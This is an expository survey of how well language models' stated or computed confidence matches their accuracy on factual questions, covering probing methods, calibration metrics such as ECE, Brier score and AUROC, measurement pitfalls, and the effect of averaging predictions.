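# Calibration of language model confidence on knowledge questions

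## What calibration means for a model that answers factual questions

A language model is calibrated if the confidence score attached to each answer matches how often such answers are right. If a model gives a thousand answers with a confidence of 80% and about 800 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 600 are right, it is overconfident, and if 950 are right, it is underconfident.

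Statisticians studied calibration for decades before anyone applied it to chatbots. Language models complicate it because many questions can test the same fact, the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the confidence number can come from several sources that may give different values.

### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. If x is the question and the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, then

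P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a model gives "New" a probability of 0.2 after some question, and gives "Jersey" a probability of 0.95 after "New", the answer "New Jersey" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities rather than multiply them, which is equivalent. Masked models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, instead predict a hidden word anywhere in a sentence from the words on both sides of it.

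Researchers can test both kinds of model on facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) start from facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object (Dante, born in, Florence) and turn each into a fill-in sentence, "Dante was born in ___". They say a model knows the fact if it predicts the missing object. They accept only single-token answers, because longer ones require extra choices about how to search for and score them. A tester can also phrase the fact as an ordinary question. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (2023) does this with 12,500 facts from the public database Wikidata, using one template per relation. The example from here on is one of its questions, "Where did Albert Einstein die?", whose answer is Princeton.

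Researchers call this kind of testing factual probing and use it to find out which facts a model learned from its training text.

### A wrong answer has two possible causes

Suppose a model is asked where Einstein died and wrongly answers "Berlin". It may never have learned the fact in training, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it with this wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) calls the first case an empty shelf and the second a lost key, and points out that counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish them. An empty shelf calls for a larger model or more training text, while a lost key calls for better ways of retrieving what the model already knows.

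*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which changing one word of a prompt changed BERT's answer about who makes DirectX, a Microsoft product. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT's top answer was Intel, with a log-probability of −1.06, and Microsoft came second with −2.21. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.11. For "DirectX is created by ___", Microsoft came first, with 0.11 against 0.10 for Intel. A tester who tried only the first prompt would have concluded that BERT did not know the fact. The wrong top answer also had about three times the probability of the correct one, and calibration concerns this kind of mismatch between confidence and correctness.

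Petroni and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both conclude that a test with one wording gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. A model may indeed know some of the facts it gets wrong, but a lower bound also requires that every right answer reflect knowledge. In the data that Jiang and colleagues use, French is the correct answer to more than half of the items about people's native language. A model that always answered "French" would get most of these items right while knowing almost nothing about the people.

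Studies also differ in how many wordings of a question a model must answer correctly to count as knowing a fact. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between knowing a fact in any form and knowing it in every form, and tests for "any". Calderon and colleagues use both standards under different names. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context close to the original source text. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers four questions about it correctly, two in each direction (what did this person do, and who did this?). *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the correct answer and leaves the model to produce the rest. All of these tests give a yes or no for each fact, while confidence is a more graded measure.

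### Three places to get a confidence from

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods for measuring confidence that need no extra training into three groups, based on what they use: the probability of the answer, the consistency of repeated answers, or the confidence the model states in words. The numbers in the Einstein example below are invented.

**Answer probability.** When asked where someone died, a model might give "Princeton" a probability of 0.30, "Berlin" 0.15 and "Zurich" 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other continuations. Its confidence in Princeton is probably not 0.30, because much of the rest may be on "New Jersey", "the United States" or "He died in", none of which is wrong. The probability of a string of words is not the probability that the fact is right. It also depends on vocabulary. Janeiro and colleagues remark that a model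 trained on more Brazilian Portuguese might give a higher probability to *ônibus* than to *autocarro*, though both mean "bus".

One common fix is to compare the answer only with a list of candidates. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, divide the probability of the chosen answer by the total for all candidates, which here gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, do much the same with whole sentences. They score "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" against the same sentence with Iran or another place substituted, then rescale the scores to add up to 1. Another convention is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. This gives "New Jersey" in the earlier example 0.44 instead of 0.19. Kim and Kang (2026) stress in *Same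 Answer, Different Confidence* that the probability of an answer also depends on all the text before it, including instructions. The probability of "Princeton" therefore varies with the method and the preceding text, and a tester has to say which version they used.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models often withhold them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) describes access as narrowing. Anthropic's Claude models never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, for at most five candidate tokens per position. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) do not expose them.

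A tester without access to a model's probabilities can estimate its confidence by asking a question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree. One way is to vary the wording, so that "Where did Albert Einstein die?" becomes "In which town did Albert Einstein die?" or "What was Albert Einstein's place of death?" If four wordings out of five produce Princeton, the confidence is 0.8. Kissling and colleagues use this share as one of their measures, and in another they combine it with the answer probabilities. The tester can also keep one wording and sample, which means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so that the same question can yield different answers.

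Both methods rest on the intuition that a confident model gives stable answers, but they are different tests. Twenty samples of one wording may all be "Berlin" because of a quirk in that wording, which only rewording the question would reveal. Neither method helps against an error the model has learned thoroughly, since the model will repeat it however the question is asked. Measuring agreement also takes several queries per question and requires a rule for deciding whether "Princeton" and "Princeton, New Jersey" count as the same answer.

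The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it in the prompt. Kim and Kang use a prompt that requests a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. The reply might be "Princeton, 0.95". In a variant, P(True), the model rates a proposed answer. Stated confidence needs only text, so it works with any chatbot. But the 0.95 is also generated text, and nothing in how the model works forces it to match the probability the model assigns to "Princeton" or the share of question wordings that produced that answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another. They also note that ordinary users see only the text. Users infer confidence from hedges and refusals too, which are harder to turn into a number.

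One model has produced three confidence values for the same question, 0.60, 0.8 and 0.95. Einstein did die in Princeton, but that fact is compatible with all three. We would have to test all three sources on many questions to know which one to trust.

### Perfect calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p between 0 and 1, a share p of the answers at that level are right:

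P(right | confidence = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that". The same condition applies to confidence from any source, though a model may meet it with one source and fail with another.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and it depends on which set is chosen. Suppose a model assigns 0.8 confidence to each of 100 answers about capital cities and 100 answers about places of death, and gets 95 of the capitals and 65 of the places of death right. It is calibrated over the full set, because 160 of the 200 answers (80%) are correct. But it is underconfident about capitals and overconfident about places of death, so its confidence would mislead someone who asks only about places of death.

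Calibration is different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. A model that always reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time is more accurate but less well calibrated.

**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always reports 0.7 gets 0.5 because its confidence is the same for every answer. A model that is right half the time and reports 0.99 for each right answer and 0.95 for each wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and a tester could discard every error by rejecting answers with confidence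 below 0.97. But this model is badly calibrated, because its confidence averages 0.97 and it is right only half the time. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, which is why *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports it as a measure of discrimination alongside a separate measure of calibration.

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate calibration by comparing two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which flags its errors. Strictly speaking, flagging errors is discrimination. Their own example of a model with a constant confidence of 0.7 shows that a model can be calibrated without flagging any errors.

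### Base models and post-trained models

To build a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict text. The result is called a base model. They then use examples of good replies, human feedback and other rewards to train the base model to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage called post-training.

How a tester should ask for a fact depends on whether the model has been post-trained. A base model will readily continue "Albert Einstein died in", but it may follow a question with more questions, as in a quiz. Calderon and colleagues note that a post-trained model can continue a cut-off sentence in several plausible ways without stating the fact, so they also test each fact with a direct question.

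Post-training also affects what the probabilities stand for. Text prediction penalises a base model when its probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, so there is some reason to expect them to behave like frequencies. These are frequencies of text, however, and a popular myth may appear more often than its correction. Post-training rewards replies that people or automatic graders score highly, which need not keep the probabilities in line with any frequency.

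### Two meanings of "augmentation"

Test-time augmentation comes from image recognition, where a program flips or crops a picture, classifies each version and combines the results. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* applies the procedure to questions. A program automatically rewrites the question, for instance by swapping in synonyms or by translating it into another language and back. The model answers each version, and a final step combines the answers into one answer with one confidence. The rewrites add no new information about the question's subject. They may also change the question's meaning, even when only one word is different, whereas flipping a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows.

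Retrieval augmentation adds looked-up text to the model's input. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) places a passage of context alongside each fill-in sentence. Jiang, Araki and colleagues append the first paragraph of a relevant Wikipedia article and call this "input augmentation", a name easily confused with the rewording of questions. If the answer is Princeton and the added paragraph mentions Princeton, a correct answer may show only that the model can read the paragraph. This is fine for someone who wants the answer, but the test no longer isolates what the model learned in training.

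### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how well confidence matches accuracy comes from mathematics, experiments and surveys of existing models, each with its limits. A mathematical argument can prove how averaging several predictions affects confidence, if its assumptions hold. Controlled experiments keep the model and the facts fixed and change one thing, such as the wording, to identify what causes a difference in calibration. Comparisons across many models can reveal patterns by size or type, but the models also differ in many other ways. Measurements of deployed chatbots cover the systems people use, but researchers often can't see the token probabilities or how the models were trained. Training experiments change the model itself, so they are the most direct test of whether a particular kind of training improves or damages calibration.

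## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, a tester needs a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether it is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. It gets four of the first five right and two of the second five. Its accuracy is 60% and its average confidence is 75%. These ten answers are enough to calculate all the common measures.

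### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, all points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The ten answers give two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). Both lie below the diagonal, the second one further.

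Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If bin m holds n_m of the N answers, then

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

For the ten answers, the ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. ECE became a standard measure after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that neural networks were becoming less well calibrated even as they made fewer errors.

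Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. In the example, all of the 0.15 is overconfidence.

Testers usually divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, often ten or fifteen. This works badly when a model gives nearly all its answers a confidence above 0.9, because one or two bins then hold nearly all the answers. Adaptive calibration error uses the same formula but puts an equal number of answers in each bin. Kissling and colleagues use twenty such bins for 7,731 facts, or almost 390 answers per bin.

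With two bins of five, the adaptive version also gives 0.15 for the ten answers. With five bins of two, one bin would mix a 0.9 with a 0.6, and the result would depend on which of the tied answers went into it. Kissling and colleagues leave the measure out when confidence is the share of five wordings that agree, because that share can take only a few values and ties are common. Other papers use the abbreviation ACE for different things.

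### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and gets four right, each right answer contributes 0.01 and the wrong one 0.81. If it gives five more at 0.6 and gets two right, each right answer contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. A model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so 0.25 is a rough benchmark for a bad score.

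This number mixes several qualities, and a standard formula separates them. Let a_k be the accuracy among the answers with confidence c_k, and a the overall accuracy. Then

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

- **Reliability**, the first term, is a squared version of the calibration error. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025.
- **Resolution**, the second term, measures how far the groups differ from each other in accuracy. Here it is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The formula subtracts it because a larger value is better.
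- **Uncertainty**, the last term, depends only on the accuracy. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Together they give 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The split is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Bins that cover a range of confidences leave a small remainder.

The reliability term is also the amount by which the best possible correction of the model's confidence values would improve its Brier score. If the tester replaces every 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.6 with 0.4, the score falls from 0.225 to 0.200, and the improvement of 0.025 equals the reliability term. Berta and colleagues base their method of measuring calibration error on this identity.

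The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, so it can't gain by exaggerating or hedging. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a report of q has an expected score of 0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q², which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 0.6.

### AUROC and the accuracy-rejection curve

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, compares every right answer with every wrong one. A tie counts as half:

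AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(equal confidence)

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence (0.9 versus 0.6) in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows how much accuracy someone could gain by declining to answer when confidence is low. The tester discards answers in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, and plots the accuracy of the rest. With all ten answers, accuracy is 60%. Dropping the five at 0.6 raises it to 80% but also discards two of the six right answers. No threshold gives more than 80%, because the remaining wrong answer has the same confidence as the four right ones. The risk-coverage curve plots the same information as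 error rate against the share of answers kept.

Averaging the accuracy over every number of answers kept, from one to ten, summarizes the curve in one figure. In the example, this average is 0.73 if ties are ordered at random. It would be 0.60 if all ten answers were in random order, and 0.89 if the six right answers came before the four wrong ones.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulate a larger case that happens to have the same AUROC. Their simulated model is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining uncertain questions, it must discard 52% of its right answers. They estimate that this loss falls to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The AUROCs they collect from published work on factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

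### Zero calibration error with useless confidence

Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but reports 0.6 for every one. Like the earlier model that always reported 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. The table also includes the corrected version of the first model, which reports 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.6.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
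|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The constant model has a lower ECE than the original model and the same ECE as the corrected one. Its Brier score is the worst of the three, but only slightly worse than the original's, because the original's miscalibration cancels most of what it gains by distinguishing better answers from worse ones. Getting a low ECE with constant confidence is even easier when accuracy is high. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can then produce a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.97 has an ECE of 0.02.

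AUROC has the opposite weakness. It does not detect overconfidence, as the earlier model that reported only 0.99 and 0.95 showed, or underconfidence. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an extreme case in which a model can have a perfect AUROC of 1 with no confidence above 0.001.

### When "calibration" means AUROC

Some writers call a model well calibrated on the basis of its AUROC. Loose definitions make this mistake easy. Jiang and colleagues give the correct formula for calibration, but their abstract describes it as probabilities being "well correlated" with correctness. The first model's confidences correlate with correctness but are still too high. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists AUROC and the areas under the accuracy-rejection and risk-coverage curves as ranking measures, and treats calibration and scoring as separate categories.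 Yona and colleagues point out that psychologists call discrimination "resolution", which is also the name of a term in the Brier score.

Reporting AUROC alone can be reasonable. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does so because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples gives only coarse values, though either signal could still rank answers well.

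Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, while Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first. The answer depends largely on whether the user has labelled questions. Someone with a few hundred can learn, for example, that the model is right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and correct its numbers accordingly. This correction won't move a right answer above a wrong one that the model ranked higher, so good discrimination is harder for this user to get than good calibration. Someone who sees a single "90%" from a chatbot can't correct it and needs the number to be right already.

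Temperature scaling is a common correction of this kind. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fits it on 1,000 separate questions to minimise ECE and treats AUROC as unaffected, because the order of the confidences stays the same. That is guaranteed only if the correction applies the same increasing function to every confidence. With three or more candidates, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has candidate probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first question's top answer has the higher confidence, but a temperature of 0.5 changes the two top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.57, which reverses the order.

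### How bins and sample size change the ECE

If a tester puts all ten answers into one bin, the accuracy is 0.60, the average confidence is 0.75, and the ECE is still 0.15, because both original bins were overconfident. If four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right instead of two, that group would be underconfident by 0.2. Two bins would still give an ECE of 0.15, but a single bin would give |0.80 − 0.75| = 0.05. Wide bins let opposite errors cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Pooling different kinds of answers can have the same effect. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the calibration plots for the separate options of multiple-choice questions deviate from the diagonal in different ways, and the errors cancel in the combined plot.

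Stated confidence is especially sensitive to bin edges because models tend to give round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and found that most of its stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100. The relative difference in ECE between using 10 and 20 bins was up to about 13%. Confidences of 95 and 100 usually fall in the same bin when there are 10 bins, but in separate bins when there are 20. A change of this size could reverse the ranking of models with similar ECEs, but it wouldn't make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated.

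Narrow bins, by contrast, each hold few answers, so chance has more influence on their measured accuracy. Chance pushes accuracy above confidence in some bins and below it in others, but these errors don't cancel because ECE uses absolute gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model gave five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6, its ECE would average 0.14 over repeated samples, so the 0.15 in the worked example is hardly evidence of miscalibration. With 500 answers at each level, the average from chance alone would be about 0.014, and an ECE of 0.15 would be clear evidence of miscalibration.

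*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how expected calibration error (ECE) varies with sample size, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on WinoBias, a 771-item test of gender bias. Over 100 random subsets of 50 items, the average ECE was 0.263, with a standard deviation of 0.038. With 500 items, the average was 0.240 and the standard deviation was 0.008. The 0.008 figure is probably too small, because subsets of 500 out of 771 items overlap heavily.

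*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) showed that the upward bias in ECE can differ between models, which can distort their rankings, and proposed subtracting an estimate of the bias. In simulations, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) found that the bias was worse for better-calibrated models. ECE is therefore least reliable for judging small improvements to a model that is already well calibrated.

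Recent work offers several remedies:

- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method called ECE-sweep, which raises the number of bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.
- Berta and colleagues fit a correction on one part of the data and measure on the rest how much it improves the score. A correction that has only learned noise brings no improvement on new data, so chance gaps no longer push the estimate up. They tested estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, with labels generated so that the true error was known. For the ordinary calibration error, most methods that fit and measure on the same data came out too high in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of their own method did so in 13% to 34%, and tend to err on the low side. These were not language models, and many were so well calibrated that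 any method would struggle.
- Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, do without bins. They sort the answers by confidence, take each answer's outcome minus its confidence, and multiply neighbouring differences. For a calibrated model the products average zero. For an overconfident model both differences tend to be negative, so the products tend to be positive.

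Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no estimator of the squared calibration error is accurate for all possible data, however large the sample. If every answer has a slightly different confidence, the tester sees only one outcome at each value and can't rule out that accuracy varies sharply between nearby values. Every estimate therefore has to assume that answers with similar confidence are about equally likely to be right, which is usually plausible.

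A tester needs far more questions to detect a small difference in calibration than a large one. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* cites theoretical work in which the error of binned ECE shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) measured a larger difference, between base models and their post-trained versions. In eight of nine settings, fewer than 200 labelled questions were enough on average to show that the base model had the lower ECE.

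### Choices about which probability to score

A tester can measure calibration on the model's top answer alone or on the probabilities of all candidate answers. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that with more than two candidates, a model can be perfectly calibrated in one sense and not in the other. They also warn that long candidate lists make the all-candidate error look small. Suppose a model chooses among 60 places, gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 and is right 60% of the time. Its top-answer error is 0.30. The other 59 places share a probability of 0.1 when they should share 0.4, an error of only about 0.005 each. Averaged over all 60 candidates, the error is 0.01, mostly because the model gives low probabilities to places that nobody would have guessed.

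The list also affects the top answer's confidence. In the Einstein example, Princeton's share of the list was 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. With the same model, that share rises to 0.86 if the tester leaves out Berlin, which had 0.15, and falls to 0.50 if the tester adds "New York" with a probability of 0.10. The top share of a four-candidate list can't be below 0.25. The list also changes the accuracy by ruling out every answer that isn't on it. Kissling and colleagues find that calibration improves with more options, so two studies with lists of different lengths don't measure quite the same thing.

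The confidence in a multi-token answer can be the probability of the whole string or the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This choice can also change how answers rank, and therefore AUROC. For example, "New Jersey" has a string probability of 0.19 and a geometric mean of 0.44, so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.30 ranks above it by the first method and below it by the second.

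### Grading errors as calibration errors

All of these measures assume that the answers were graded correctly. Suppose the reference answer is "Princeton", the model writes "Princeton, New Jersey" with a confidence of 0.9, and the grader accepts only exact matches. The grader then marks one of the four right answers at 0.9 as wrong, which makes the model look more overconfident. The ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the Brier score rises from 0.225 to 0.305, and AUROC drops from 0.71 to 0.60.

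Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how much the grading method matters. Two language models answered questions from three public datasets and stated their confidence. The researchers used exact-match grades to choose between the raw confidence and simple alternatives, mostly corrected versions of it, and then had people grade 141 held-out answers. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people judged correct (42%) and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong. The selected confidence scores were better than raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points under exact-match grading but worse by 0.103 under human grading.

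Each correct answer that the grader rejects improves the relative score of whichever rule gave it less confidence, so a grader that errs mostly in this direction makes low confidence look better than it is. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test with 255 new questions, raw confidence again did better under human grading, but only by 0.017, and the interval included zero, so the reversal is less certain than the first result suggests. The high rate of rejected correct answers is better established, at least for questions with free-form answers. Jiang and colleagues had left such questions out of their study because they found them too hard to grade.

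Using a language model as the grader reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues tested three kinds of model grader that were given only the list of reference answers. These graders scored correct answers an average of 0.16 to 0.20 below full marks, often because the list was incomplete. For a grader that could also use retrieved evidence, the shortfall was 0.08. Model graders also sometimes give no verdict. For four earlier graders, 79% to 89% of the unjudged answers were correct, so dropping them would make the tested model look less accurate than it is.

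### Comparing models with different accuracy

ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. If a model gives every answer the confidence q and has accuracy a, its ECE is |a − q|. Two models that always report 0.95 and are right 90% and 60% of the time have ECEs of 0.05 and 0.35, although neither adjusts its confidence to the question. The Brier score also depends on both accuracy and confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real models in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.67.

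Some researchers compare models at equal accuracy. One method keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another gives the stronger model's wrong answers more weight until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. A third has both models rate the same set of candidate answers. The model that had looked better calibrated often no longer did under these methods. Depending on the setting, this happened in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, and in up to 65% of comparisons between models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

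A ranking of models by expected calibration error (ECE) may still be correct even if adjusting for accuracy reverses it. A model that reports 0.9 for every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If a tester reweights its answers to match the 60% accuracy of a rival, its ECE becomes 0.30, even though its confidence was accurate on the original questions. A model can become better calibrated by knowing more. Raw ECE shows whether users can trust a model's stated confidence on a given set of questions, but not whether a lower error comes from more knowledge or from better awareness of its limits. Adjusting for accuracy attempts to isolate the effect of that awareness.

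Wu and Gales cite earlier work showing that AUROC values are not comparable between models. Each model's AUROC is calculated from its own right and wrong answers, and a stronger model may make only the errors that are hardest to detect. It can then have a lower AUROC than a weaker model, even if it would be better at spotting the weaker model's mistakes.

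## Why averaging several predictions changes confidence

A tester who asks a question in several wordings has to combine the results into one answer and one confidence. The simplest way is to average each candidate answer's probability over the wordings and choose the candidate with the highest average. Statisticians call this kind of average a linear pool. Machine learning researchers call the combination an ensemble and the individual predictions its members.

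Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B. Across three wordings of the question, a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to A, and the rest to B each time. The average for A is 0.6, so the ensemble's answer is A with a confidence of 0.6.

### The ensemble confidence inequality

The top answer is A for the first two wordings, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and B for the third, with 0.9. The members' mean confidence is therefore 0.87, well above the ensemble's 0.6. The difference can never go the other way. If p_m(y) is the probability of answer y under wording m, then for M wordings

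max_y (1/M) Σ p_m(y) ≤ (1/M) Σ max_y p_m(y)

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its confidence cannot exceed their mean confidence, because no member's probability for the ensemble's answer can exceed its probability for its own top answer.

The third wording causes the whole gap in the example because it contributes 0.1 to the ensemble's confidence and 0.9 to the members' mean. If the three wordings had given A 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the ensemble's confidence and the members' mean would both be 0.8. Averaging therefore lowers confidence below the members' mean only on questions where the wordings disagree about the top answer. It can also raise confidence above that of the original wording. If the original gives A 0.6 and two rewordings give it 0.9, the average is 0.8.

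The same rule applies to votes. If the tester sees only the answers and assigns each a confidence of 1, two votes for A and one for B give the ensemble a confidence of 0.67 in A, while the members' mean confidence is 1.

Averaging improves calibration only if the members are overconfident to begin with. For example, members with a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 65% are overconfident by 22 points. If averaging lowers the confidence to 72% and leaves the accuracy unchanged, the overconfidence shrinks to 7 points. If the accuracy had been 87%, the same drop in confidence would have made the answers underconfident by 15 points.

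### The squared-error identity

Averaging has a more reliable effect on squared error, the quantity behind the Brier score. Let p_m be the probability of A under wording m, p̄ the average of these probabilities, and z the outcome, which is 1 if A is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each member's error has two parts:

p_m − z = (p_m − p̄) + (p̄ − z)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging gives

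(p̄ − z)² = (1/M) Σ (p_m − z)² − (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The average's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. Suppose three members give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. Their spread is (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.127, whichever answer is right. If A is right, the members' squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.287. Subtracting the spread gives 0.160, which equals (0.6 − 1)². If B is right, the members' mean squared error is 0.487 and the average's squared error is 0.360.

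Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, call this the ambiguity decomposition. The spread doesn't depend on the outcome, so a tester can calculate how much an ensemble improves on its average member without knowing the right answers. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, did this with ensembles of 100 neural networks that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. When the simulated climate moved away from the one they had trained on, the networks disagreed more, and the ensemble's advantage over the average network grew.

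The identity compares the ensemble with its average member, but the relevant comparison may be with the original wording alone. That wording gives A a probability of 0.9, so its error is 0.01 if A is right and 0.81 if B is right. Averaging lowers the probability to 0.6, which changes those errors to 0.16 and 0.36. Over many questions like this one, the two methods have the same average error when A is right 75% of the time, halfway between 0.6 and 0.9. Averaging does better when A is right less often than that. The other two wordings therefore help only if the original is overconfident by more than 15 points, and a badly reworded question can make the average worse than the original however overconfident the original is.

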